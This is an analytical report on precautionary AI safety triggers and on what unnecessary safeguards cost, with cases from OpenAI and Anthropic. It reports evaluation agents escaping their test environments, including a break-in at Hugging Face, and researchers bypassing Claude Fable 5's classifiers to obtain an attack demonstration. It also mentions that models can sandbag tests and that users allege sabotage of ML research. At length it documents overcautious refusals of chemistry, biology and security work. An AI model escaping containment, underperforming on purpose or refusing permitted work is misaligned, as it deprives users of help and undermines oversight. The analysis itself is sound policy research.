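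Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reports that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI still immediately restricted the model's access to networks and tools, began monitoring all of its work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the stricter controls. The company had recent reasons to worry about its own test environments. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its evaluation agents had escaped from them at least three times in three weeks, though OpenAI said that Astra was not involved in the best-known incident, a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

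On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that had not been known before. In sessions led by experts, it took control of a computer through a well-defended browser and gave an ordinary user account full control of a well-defended operating system.

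This is far better evidence than an exam score, because Astra did the dangerous thing itself. A strict reader could still object that the definition says "many" critical systems, while the published examples involve one browser and one operating system. OpenAI based its conclusion on the whole investigation, which outsiders can't fully check. It restated the finding two days later in its *Safety overview* (2026), when it released the model.

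When OpenAI released Astra, it at first limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempted jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. The company expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work. It is unclear how much the August activation delayed Astra, because OpenAI had also paused some of its training for two weeks in response to the Hugging Face incident.

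### What became of the five cases

| Model | Main evidence | Developer's wording | Safeguards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Clear gains on stand-ins for weapons work | "could not rule out the need" | Classifiers for biological weapons, more than 100 security controls | Left open |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Small gains on models already near the threshold | no "definitive evidence" | Refusals, expert review of flagged requests | Left open |
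| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Passed all three canary thresholds | "cannot rule out the possibility" | Monitoring, identity checks, rerouting to a weaker model | Left open |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Survey of 16 staff | "does not cross this threshold" | ASL-3 already in place, sabotage report added | No activation, and Anthropic soon changed the threshold |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Preliminary cyber tests, then working attacks | "cannot rule out" | Isolation, monitoring, paused work, limited access | Confirmed on 1 September |

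Developers confirmed one of the four activations, left three open and withdrew none. In the worked example, the trigger with the weaker test was unnecessary about three times in four. If the real triggers are similar, none has been withdrawn mainly because developers have not finished the follow-up, rather than because every activation was needed.

Developers have little reason to finish studying whether a model needs its safeguards. A study costs money, and a better model usually replaces the one under study within months. Once the safeguards exist, extending them to the next model is fairly cheap, whereas a company that removed them and turned out to be wrong would take all the blame. Anthropic deployed Opus 4.5 under ASL-3. In February 2026, seven months after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was still "treating" its models as High in biology. By August, though, it described later models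 as having been assessed at High in cybersecurity.

The tally covers only two companies, and only one of its cases has been resolved. One confirmation out of one is compatible with a true confirmation rate of anywhere from about 3 to 100 percent. That case is also in the field where confirmation is easiest. And the table can't include the usual kind of miss, in which a developer wrongly clears a model and so announces nothing.

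### Why an activation over biology is hard to confirm

Astra could demonstrate its ability without hurting anyone because it attacked copies of real software on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI began reporting the two new flaws to the program's maintainers. For biological weapons, the closest substitute for such a test is a trial in which novices, some of them with help from AI, attempt harmless tasks that need similar skills.

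*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports such a trial, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with the AI models of the time or with the internet alone, on laboratory tasks like those involved in building a virus from its genetic code. The main measure was the share of people who completed the core tasks, which was 5.2 percent (4 of 77) in the group with AI and 6.6 percent (5 of 76) in the other group.

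This result is weak evidence that the activations of mid-2025 were false positives, because with so few successes the data are also compatible with AI nearly doubling the completion rate. A trial would need roughly 640 people, four times as many as this one, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, although those differences could be due to chance.

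The result is still evidence, since by a rough calculation it is about two and a half times as likely if AI makes no difference as if AI doubles the completion rate. A developer who thought a doubling 20 percent likely before the trial should now think it about 9 percent likely. That is above the 4.8 percent cut-off in the worked example, so the safeguards would stay on. Someone deciding whether to apply the label "helps novices make biological weapons" would have refused before the trial and should be more confident in refusing now.

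The average result across novices may also be the wrong thing to measure. The experts who tried ChatGPT agent thought the real threat came from resourceful, persistent novices, who may be rare among volunteers. Neither company has said how large an improvement would count as "significant" or "meaningful" help, so even a very precise trial might not settle whether a model had reached the threshold.

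The other difficulty is that testing takes time. The trial's results appeared in February 2026, about eight months after it began, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex the same month. Anyone worried about newer models can reasonably object that the trial did not test them. The delay also weakens the argument from irreversibility. In the earlier example, a better test due after one quarter lowered the cut-off for acting from 6.7 to 1.8 percent. If the test takes three quarters, the cut-off is about 5.1 percent, so most of the benefit of waiting for better evidence is gone.

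### A legal presumption that a developer can rebut

The European Union's AI Act (2024) handles the same uncertainty by law. If a developer uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) to train a general-purpose AI model, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will. It must then test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

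The developer may argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply. As under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, a lack of evidence counts towards stricter treatment, but here an outside body judges the case for an exemption, so a developer can't exempt its own model on the basis of a staff survey.

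If the duties are heavy enough, the law also gives a developer an incentive to collect evidence that its model is harmless, because proving this frees it from them. Under a voluntary policy, the developer can leave the question open indefinitely, as both companies have done in biology.

A model can deceptively lower its score on any test in the table, but not the computing power used to train it. The developer also knows that figure before anyone can use the finished model. But computing power is a poor measure of ability, as Koessler and colleagues pointed out. A wasteful developer can exceed the limit with a mediocre model, while an efficient one can train a dangerous model below it. The Commission can reduce the number of misses by designating models that fall under the limit, but it would first need evidence of what they can do.

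## What unnecessary safeguards cost users and developers

While a developer hasn't settled whether a model needs its safeguards, users go without some answers, and the developer spends computing power and staff time and may lose customers. How much of this is waste depends on two different errors.

### Two layers of false positive

A developer can add safeguards to a model that doesn't need them, which is a false positive about the model. A classifier can block a harmless request, which is a false positive about the request. Either can happen without the other. Well-chosen classifiers on a dangerous model will still block some students' harmless requests, and unnecessary classifiers on a weak model may affect very few users.

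If a model is harmless, every block does harm without protecting anyone. This is true even when the classifier correctly identifies a would-be attacker, because the model could not have helped them. If the model is dangerous, correct blocks do some good, but wrong ones do as much harm as before, and possibly more, because users lose more when they are denied a better model's answer.

A model can also be dangerous in some ways and harmless in others. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with strict classifiers, and gave only selected partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate an attack. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the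 same demonstration.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, and admitted that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. If the company's tests were right, those extra blocks prevent very little harm, although the model needs safeguards for other abilities. The classifier probably also helped end the US government's restrictions on the model, which were imposed because of Amazon's report and lifted after Anthropic's changes.

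### Ninety-five right blocks and ten thousand wrong ones

Suppose users send a dangerous model 10 million requests, of which 100 (1 in 100,000) are malicious. A classifier catches 95 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It therefore blocks 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the blocked requests are malicious.

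Catching every malicious request would add only five correct blocks. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.01 percent would leave about 1,000 wrong blocks, and roughly 1 block in 12 would be correct.

The classifier is still worth running if each correct block prevents more than about 105 times the harm that a wrong block causes. If a wrong block wastes 10 dollars' worth of someone's time, a correct block has to prevent about 1,050 dollars of expected harm. A correct block would do that by lowering the chance of an attack with a weapon that could do a trillion dollars of damage by about one in a billion. The same classifier could easily do more harm than good if it screened for requests that could at worst help someone deface a website.

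If the developer thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous, the expected benefit of a correct block falls to a tenth, while the 10,000 wrong blocks remain. To justify the safeguard, a correct block would then have to prevent about 1,050 times the harm of a wrong one, assuming that the model is dangerous. Reducing the chance of a trillion-dollar attack by about one in a hundred million would still be enough. Precaution can therefore be justified despite a great many wrong blocks when the threat is a pandemic, but the case for it is much weaker for lesser harms.

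These inputs are invented, and nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of requests that are malicious. The example also spreads wrong blocks evenly across all users, when in practice some users are wrongly blocked more often than others.

### Chemists, biologists and security engineers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's classifiers for weapons questions made the model much harder to misuse without refusing a significant share of ordinary traffic. They did much worse on specialised science, wrongly blocking 26 percent of chemistry questions from GPQA, a set written to challenge experts, compared with 1.5 percent of those from MMLU, a broad exam for AI models. If blocks were independent, someone asking ten chemistry questions would have an 86 percent chance of avoiding a block at the MMLU rate and a 5 percent chance at the GPQA rate.

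Larger classifiers generally blocked fewer harmless chemistry questions at the same level of protection. A developer can therefore reduce unnecessary refusals by paying for more computing power. In May 2025, Anthropic described the overhead as "moderate" after pre-release tests.

Biologists face similar problems. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether models could screen biological sequences for hazards, using both toxins and benign sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83 percent of the toxins and 38 percent of the benign sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76 and 7 percent. Converting these rates as Landy did for his observer gives a separation, d, of about 1.3 for Sonnet 5 and 2.2 for Opus 4.8. Opus refused fewer benign sequences mainly because it was better at telling them from toxins, and only slightly because it was more lenient.

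In this task, even refusing to assess a toxin can be a failure, because a person who screens sequences wants to know which ones are dangerous, and a refusal doesn't show that the model examined the sequence. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused no sequences, toxic or harmless, so it at least gave the screener a verdict to check.

Fable 5 was far stricter at launch. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it intentionally blocked almost all biology queries, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected complaints from users who had asked about school subjects. One physician posted a screenshot in which the model appeared to refuse to discuss the biggest unanswered questions in cancer research.

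Security engineers complain of being unable to protect their own systems. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude to look for weaknesses in a product he works on. Claude found one that needed a single-line fix, and the safeguards then stopped the work. Antipov's Russian news report *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки* (2026) describes the complaint that safety filters have begun to hinder the analysis of real attacks, with Claude refusing to read another AI agent's code.

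Only people who were blocked have a reason to post about it, so these stories are weak evidence of how common the problem is. They do show that mistaken blocks can hinder people who are fixing real flaws or analysing real attacks.

### Sending the question to a weaker model

A blocked request can still get an answer. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, an older, less capable Claude model answers it and the user is told. If the block was a mistake, the user loses the difference in quality between the two answers, which is small for a question about caterpillars and may be large for a hard problem in drug design.

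Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that fewer than 5 percent of sessions had at least one such "fallback". A session can contain many requests, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 0.1 percent in the worked example. If 5 percent of sessions had a fallback and 1 session in 100,000 was malicious, at most 1 in 5,000 sessions with a fallback was malicious.

| Model | Requests affected | What happens |
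|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, at launch | Cybersecurity, most biology and chemistry, suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Writing attacks, testing systems by breaking in, professional life-science research | An Opus model answers |
| Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | Cybersecurity, biology, development of advanced language models, suspected copying | An older model answers, or the request is blocked |
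| GPT-6 Astra, at launch | The most advanced cyber abilities | OpenAI reserves them for a small group of testers |

Text the user didn't write can trigger a safeguard. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A security team that gives Claude a folder of suspicious files could therefore set off a classifier even if its question is harmless.

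Anthropic has since reduced these errors. In August 2026 it said that an update had cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, should see about 60 percent fewer cyber interventions per session than with Fable 5's earlier safeguards. Part of that drop comes from a rule change, because the new model is allowed to look for software flaws but not to write attacks that exploit them.

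Anthropic counts a false positive when a classifier flags content outside its intended scope. Research in virology, toxicology and molecular design is within that scope, so blocking a scientist who is developing a vaccine counts as correct. The company said in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research, and its later announcement says the 85 percent figure for biology applies to elementary biology and medical questions. The improvement therefore helped professional researchers least, although they stood to benefit most from the model.

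One published comparison comes close to measuring how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming ability, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9 percent. If the safeguards caused the whole gap, they prevented about one in twelve of the successes the model would otherwise have had. Some of the gap could be chance, and professional users of the looser version still work under some restrictions.

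### Safeguards that users cannot see

Fable 5 originally had hidden safeguards against requests to help develop advanced language models. According to a statement reproduced by Willison, Anthropic thought hidden safeguards could target requests more narrowly, with "very few false positives", because visible ones had to withstand people probing them. The company later called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguards visible. Fewer false positives did not make up for leaving users unable to tell when they had received a worse answer.

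Suspicion continued after the change. In November, *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reported Pietro Schirano's complaint that Claude tried to sabotage machine learning research "at every stage". An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company degraded such answers when the model was in use, but said that it had limited some AI research skills while training Fable 5.2. Users receive no notice of a limit imposed in training that they could appeal. Such a limit also makes ordinary mistakes look deliberate, so users may blame the developer for errors unrelated to safety.

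### What the developer pays

In February 2026, Anthropic said that it had put its ASL-3 protections in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but warned that this might not hold for higher levels. Holden Karnofsky, who advised the company on carrying out its policy and later joined it full-time, has described the work in more detail.

Training the classifiers was only part of the work. Engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers and keep them running smoothly and cheaply as the classifiers changed. Other staff handled complaints about wrong blocks and decided which customers to exempt. Partner companies that sell access to Claude had to run the same classifiers. Much of this work depended on busy people in different departments, who had different managers and their own opinions about what was dangerous.

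Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like its policy, but he was "pretty uncertain" whether the result was worth the energy and priority it received. He wrote that more than nine months after Anthropic activated the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. His doubt carries some weight because he helped run the programme and had good reason to defend it.

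The doubt is about what else the same people could have done, since moderate protection on many topics might have been worth more than strong protection on a few weapons topics. He had similar reservations about security. He welcomed the extra capacity that the policy brought but thought the heavy emphasis on model weights and on limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems had mixed results. Anthropic had earlier said the data limits forced it to learn how information moved through its systems, which helped it detect intruders. A safeguard can therefore be useful even if the model it protects turns out to be harmless.

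Staff are often the scarcest resource. In the month before it released Fable 5, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. It did not publish what work the other teams had to postpone.

Users also lose out when a release is delayed, and a developer can often shorten the delay by accepting more wrong blocks. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. During a six-week delay, every user would have had only an older model. If 5 percent of sessions fell back to an older model after release, it would take 120 weeks for as many sessions to miss out on the new model. This is a good argument for releasing early with a crude classifier if all sessions matter equally, but biologists bore most of the burden while programmers and lawyers got the model sooner.

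The export controls of 12 June barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. If the company was right that the reported technique revealed no special ability, customers lost about 19 days of access because of a false positive by the government.

Paused research is harder to count. OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August, but the model met the Critical threshold, so this was not a false positive. A pause over a harmless model would delay just as much work without any safety benefit.

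### Exemptions and lost customers

Developers can exempt some experts from safeguards, but exemptions burden both the developers and the experts. Under its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic manually vets organisations that want access without the weapons classifiers, checking their legitimacy, compliance with its policies and information security. It now has separate verification programmes for security work and for the life sciences.

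To apply to the security programme, techtipsy would have had to wait several business days, send an identity document and give up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. A large hospital or drug company can assign someone to fill in the forms, but an answer next week is less useful to a developer who has a flaw to fix that afternoon.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect complex attacks and partly to find and reduce false positives. This led to a dispute, since business customers with confidential data had reason to object. To address this side effect of the safeguard, Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on a system that keeps the records on the customer's own servers. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no retention, which means Anthropic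 goes without part of the protection.

Some customers turn to other models instead. Schirano told his followers that he had built a tool to send his Claude work to other companies' models. Matt Brown, a security consultant quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*, said that overcautious safeguards were pushing him to invest in his own hardware and other models. He used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank.

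The same article describes an OpenAI user who said he lost his account after using the company's coding tool to examine Samsung televisions. An OpenAI engineer replied that reverse engineering was allowed, and that the blocks were largely accidental and were being fixed. A mistaken ban does much more harm than a mistaken refusal, because the user also loses every other use of the service.

Neither company has published how many customers it lost this way, and some users who threatened to cancel may not have done so. But Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 as a response to customer complaints about price, data retention and safeguards, which suggests it saw those complaints as a commercial problem.

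When a rival lacks the same safeguards, users lose less because they can take a refused question there, but the developer loses their business. The safeguards also protect the public less, since an attacker can switch just as easily. If every developer adopted the same strict rules, users would have nowhere to go. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist predicts that if every new model had Fable 5's original biology safeguards, people could no longer ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework. Shared strict rules would also protect the public more, at least against attackers who could not run a capable open-weight model themselves.

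### Spending now as practice for later

In May 2025, Anthropic said it wanted to refine its protections "before we needed them". This suggests that part of the money spent on safeguards for a harmless model can be defended as an investment in protections for a later, dangerous one.

The argument works for costs that the developer would have to pay eventually. Suppose that safeguards cost 30 units to build and that next year's model has a 60 percent chance of needing them. If it needs them and they are not ready, its release will slip, at a cost of 40 units. Building them now has a 40 percent chance of wasting 30 units, an expected loss of 12, but saves an expected 24 by avoiding the delay, so the developer should build them now.

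Practice alone would not justify running the safeguards on this year's model if wrong blocks, computing power and lost customers cost 5 units a quarter. A year of running them would add 20 units, for a total of 32 against a saving of 24. The developer would also need some chance that this year's model is dangerous, or lessons from live use worth at least 8 units.

Some lessons seem to require real users. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic spent several weeks consulting experts, rewriting the biology classifier's rules and retraining the classifier. It also asks users to report wrong blocks. But a developer could learn a lot without refusing anyone by running a classifier silently and recording what it would have blocked, though this would use computing power and raise privacy questions.

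Events after May 2025 partly support Anthropic. Thirteen months later, it released a model that, by its own assessment, could give malicious actors significant help in biology, and it described Fable 5's classifiers as an extension of its earlier work. The company already had procedures for exemptions, complaints and reported weaknesses, and creating all of them in a month would have been hard.

That practice taught Anthropic how to operate classifiers, but much less about where to draw the line for a new threat, and it did not produce a precise classifier for this one. By 2026, Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, because it had become more worried about well-funded attackers and because models could do more real scientific work. It therefore blocked requests across most of biology and narrowed the block later, leaving users without help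 on many harmless questions in the meantime.

A developer could excuse any needless safeguard as practice for a more capable model, because one will always be on the way. This argument is more convincing when the developer says in advance what it expects to reuse. Security controls and vetting procedures carry over to the next model, but that does not help the students and engineers who did not get answers this year.

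## What happens to warnings and assessments when triggers fire often

When a developer activates safeguards on doubtful evidence, it also sends governments, rival companies and the public a signal about its model. If it does so often, they learn less from each activation and may stop paying attention. And if activating safeguards is burdensome enough, the people who assess the model have a reason not to find that it has reached the threshold.

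### What outsiders learn from an activation

The trigger in the worked example fires for 97 percent of models with the dangerous ability and 63 percent of those without it. An outsider who hears that it fired should therefore raise the probability that the model has the ability only from the base rate of 20 percent to about 28 percent. The label very rarely goes to a model without the ability, so learning that a model received it should raise the probability to about 90 percent.

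A "not reached" result is more informative from a sensitive trigger than from a label. If the trigger does not fire, the probability that the model has the ability falls to about 2 percent, whereas a model that fails to earn the label still has an 18 percent chance of having it. Outsiders therefore learn most from a sensitive trigger when it does not fire, although news reports rarely cover cleared models.

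Several activations together are stronger evidence than one, but the evidence builds up slowly. An outsider would need seven independent activations for the same model to reach the 83 percent that the publisher required for its label. Real activations are far from independent, because developers use similar tests and share similar worries about the next generation of models.

A developer can tell outsiders much more by publishing the scores. The trigger in the example fires at any score above −0.32. A model that scores 0 has about an 8 percent chance of having the ability, and a model that scores 2 has about a 62 percent chance. Someone who knows only that the safeguards are on would have to estimate a 28 percent chance for both.

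When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, it hoped that once its models reached an important threshold, it could use the evidence it had gathered about them to press other companies and governments to act. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that this had mostly not happened. Because it had activated safeguards without being sure that its models needed them, it had only a "weak external case" for action across the industry.

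The cut-off formula helps to explain why a developer and a government that agree completely about the evidence can still act differently. A needless restriction on a whole industry does far more harm than a needless classifier on one model. A government that considers such a restriction half as bad as a miss should act only if the probability that the restriction is needed exceeds 33 percent, so an activation that implies 28 percent is not enough.

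Karnofsky (2026), who led that year's rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line". Companies would have had to cross it early enough to avoid imposing serious risk, yet late enough for a campaign for global action to have a realistic chance. Protecting people early requires a low cut-off, but persuading sceptics requires a high one, so the same announcement can hardly do both. For example, Anthropic had enough evidence to activate safeguards for Claude Opus 4, but not enough to persuade sceptics.

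Activating safeguards can still influence others by showing that the safeguards are workable. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones, and some companies have since added classifiers for bioweapons questions. Karnofsky's impression from policy discussions is that officials care a great deal about whether a safety practice is feasible without slowing the industry. A company that has run a classifier for a year can answer that question, even if nobody knows whether its model needed one.

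### Tornado warnings and hospital alarms

American weather forecasters have long worried that people will ignore tornado warnings if too many prove false. The National Weather Service counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force, and about three-quarters of its tornado warnings are false alarms by this measure. The trigger in the worked example would have a similar rate, with 72 percent of its activations involving models without the ability.

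The strongest evidence for a "cry wolf" effect comes from deaths and injuries. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States where different shares of warnings were false alarms. They estimated that an otherwise similar tornado would cause 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries where that share was one standard deviation higher. They also found that false alarms and shorter warning times did about equal harm, and thought the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or the reverse.

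For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people what they did when they heard a warning, which casualty records do not show. They completed 804 telephone interviews within weeks of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. People in counties with a larger share of false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or otherwise protected themselves. The estimated odds of acting were about 18 percent lower where the share of false alarms was ten percentage points higher.

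People's impressions of false alarms did not explain this. About 65 percent rated false alarms in their area as 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, although most of the counties had a false-alarm share above 50 percent. Those impressions also did not predict who acted. The difference may have come from something other than a conscious judgement that warnings are unreliable, such as habits that spread among neighbours or a feature of the counties that the researchers did not measure. Only 11 percent of the households in the sample took part, and Trainor and colleagues urged caution.

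A later and larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (*Cry Wolf Effect?*, 2019) ran four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, where most American tornado deaths occur. Neither a county's actual share of false alarms nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted on warnings. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had. About 58 percent agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, and respondents mainly reported feeling relief and gratitude after one.

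These answers describe what people remember doing or expect to do, which may be more responsible than what they actually do. The sample also makes an effect hard to detect. On average, about 87 percent of the warnings in the participants' counties had been false, and for about 30 percent of participants every warning had been false. Because nearly all of them live with mostly false alarms, the survey provides little evidence about how they would behave if most warnings were accurate. Earlier research on hurricanes and floods had also generally found no effect, so although forecasters have reason to worry about one, they can't be sure how large it would be.

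Lim and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ripberger and others in which both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the Weather Service, and lower trust went with weaker intentions to respond. A forecaster who raises the cut-off for issuing warnings to protect the service's credibility may therefore lose some of it by missing more tornadoes.

One expert quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* said that American forecasters' skill had not changed but that they now used "a higher threshold for warning". Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. By his 2009 estimates, though, missing more storms in exchange for fewer false alarms should leave the number of casualties about the same.

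In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) stored all the monitor data of 461 adults in intensive care. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms of all kinds, or about 5,550 per patient. Trained nurses judged whether 12,671 of the alarms for irregular heartbeats were real. *False arrhythmia alarms can be reduced by algorithm improvements* (Kaski, Vanhatalo and colleagues, 2015) reports that 88.8 percent of those were false.

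Nurses facing 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day cope by ignoring them or switching them off, according to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*. American health regulators have attributed deaths to this alarm fatigue. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* cites an official count of 237 deaths from neglected alarms between 2002 and 2004. In the survey *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, nurses who had lost trust in alarms because of false ones reported more fatigue. But the survey measured trust and fatigue at the same time, so fatigue may have led nurses to judge the alarms more harshly.

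Little of the hospital evidence applies to announcements about AI models, because the announcements are too infrequent to exhaust anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their four precautionary activations at a rate of about one every four months, whereas a nurse may hear four alarms from one patient in well under an hour.

The hospital studies are more relevant to the staff who review the requests that classifiers flag. In the earlier example, more than 99 percent of a classifier's blocks were wrong, a false alarm rate as high as that of the worst hospital monitors. A reviewer who has dismissed several thousand harmless chemistry questions may well dismiss the dangerous one too. Flagging many harmless requests can therefore make a safeguard less effective on a model that needs it.

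Tornado warnings are a closer match for activations, because both are infrequent and address the public. But residents learn within an hour or so whether a tornado came, while developers have left three of the four activations unresolved. Nothing visible happens if the safeguards work or if the model was harmless. Readers may come to regard both cases as false alarms, so even a perfectly accurate trigger could lose credibility over time.

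Cautious wording gives activations some protection against being proven false. An announcement that a company "cannot rule out" an ability remains true even if the model turns out to lack it, unlike the claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems. The public may also accept that a warning can be reasonable without coming true. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41 percent described a reasonable warning about something that then did not happen, and 35 percent described a warning that nobody had good reason to give. A developer that publishes its reasons for an activation can hope that people will see it as a reasonable warning.

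Tolerance for false alarms also depends on the response a warning calls for. Sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes, so people can forgive many false alarms, but a government that restricts an industry for a year and then finds the danger was imaginary will be much slower to act again. Karnofsky fears a similar reaction if one company stops work alone. He expects that if Anthropic paused while it could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high, most people would see it as "crying wolf". The tornado studies cannot test this prediction about policymakers, but they give some reason to think the public will tolerate a few unneeded classifiers.

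### The pressure to answer "not reached"

The people who decide whether a model has reached a threshold usually work for the company that will bear the consequences. Under Anthropic's policy before February 2026, reaching the next thresholds would have had severe consequences. The company had not worked out its ASL-4 and ASL-5 standards in detail, but Karnofsky says people generally understood them to require protecting the model's weights against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach those thresholds within two years.

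Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing AI development, potentially for years, or restricting the use of models so tightly that it would have a similar effect. The research organisation RAND describes the highest level on its widely used scale of security for model weights as "currently not possible". A finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have severely damaged Anthropic, and Karnofsky thought it would have done the public little discernible good.

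He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He felt this pressure himself, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. Since he was arguing for a new policy, he had a motive to stress the faults of the old one. Still, an employee has little to gain from telling the public that his company's safety assessments were under pressure, so his account is fairly credible.

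Anthropic's preparations for ASL-4 were also weaker because the goal seemed remote. The company had pursued its ASL-3 protections with urgency because they were ambitious but achievable. For ASL-4, Karnofsky writes, the choice seemed to be between long shots that would probably waste a lot of resources and gradual improvements made in the hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe the same perverse incentive and add another. A footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own model would then add little to the risk. If Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and relied on this clause, it would have had a reason to argue that the added risk was small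 even when it was not.

An expensive response, such as withholding a model in the earlier example, justifies a higher cut-off to some extent. But a company will set the cut-off too high if it ignores harm to other people. Suppose a miss would do 400 units of harm to the public. The company would bear only a tenth of that, through lawsuits and lost reputation, but it would bear the full expense of acting. An impartial assessor would count all 400 units, while a company that considers only its own losses would count 40.

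| What the trigger requires | Cost to the company | Impartial cut-off | Company's own cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | 1 | 0.25% | 2.4% |
| A pause in development | 40 | 9% | 50% |

When the trigger requires only classifiers, almost any serious doubt should lead both an impartial assessor and a self-interested company to act, so the company's self-interest does little damage. When it requires a pause, a 28 percent chance that the model is dangerous should lead the impartial assessor to act and the company to carry on. If 20 percent of models are dangerous, the worked test would miss about 9 percent of them at the impartial assessor's cut-off and about 57 percent at the company's. These figures are invented, but the assessor and the company disagree across the range of probabilities that precautionary triggers are meant for.

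The pressure also makes a verdict of "not reached" less informative. The verdict would lower the probability from 20 to about 4 percent if outsiders knew that the assessor was using the impartial cut-off, but only to 13 percent if they knew that the assessor was using the company's. Outsiders usually do not know which cut-off the assessor used, so even an honest verdict loses some of its value.

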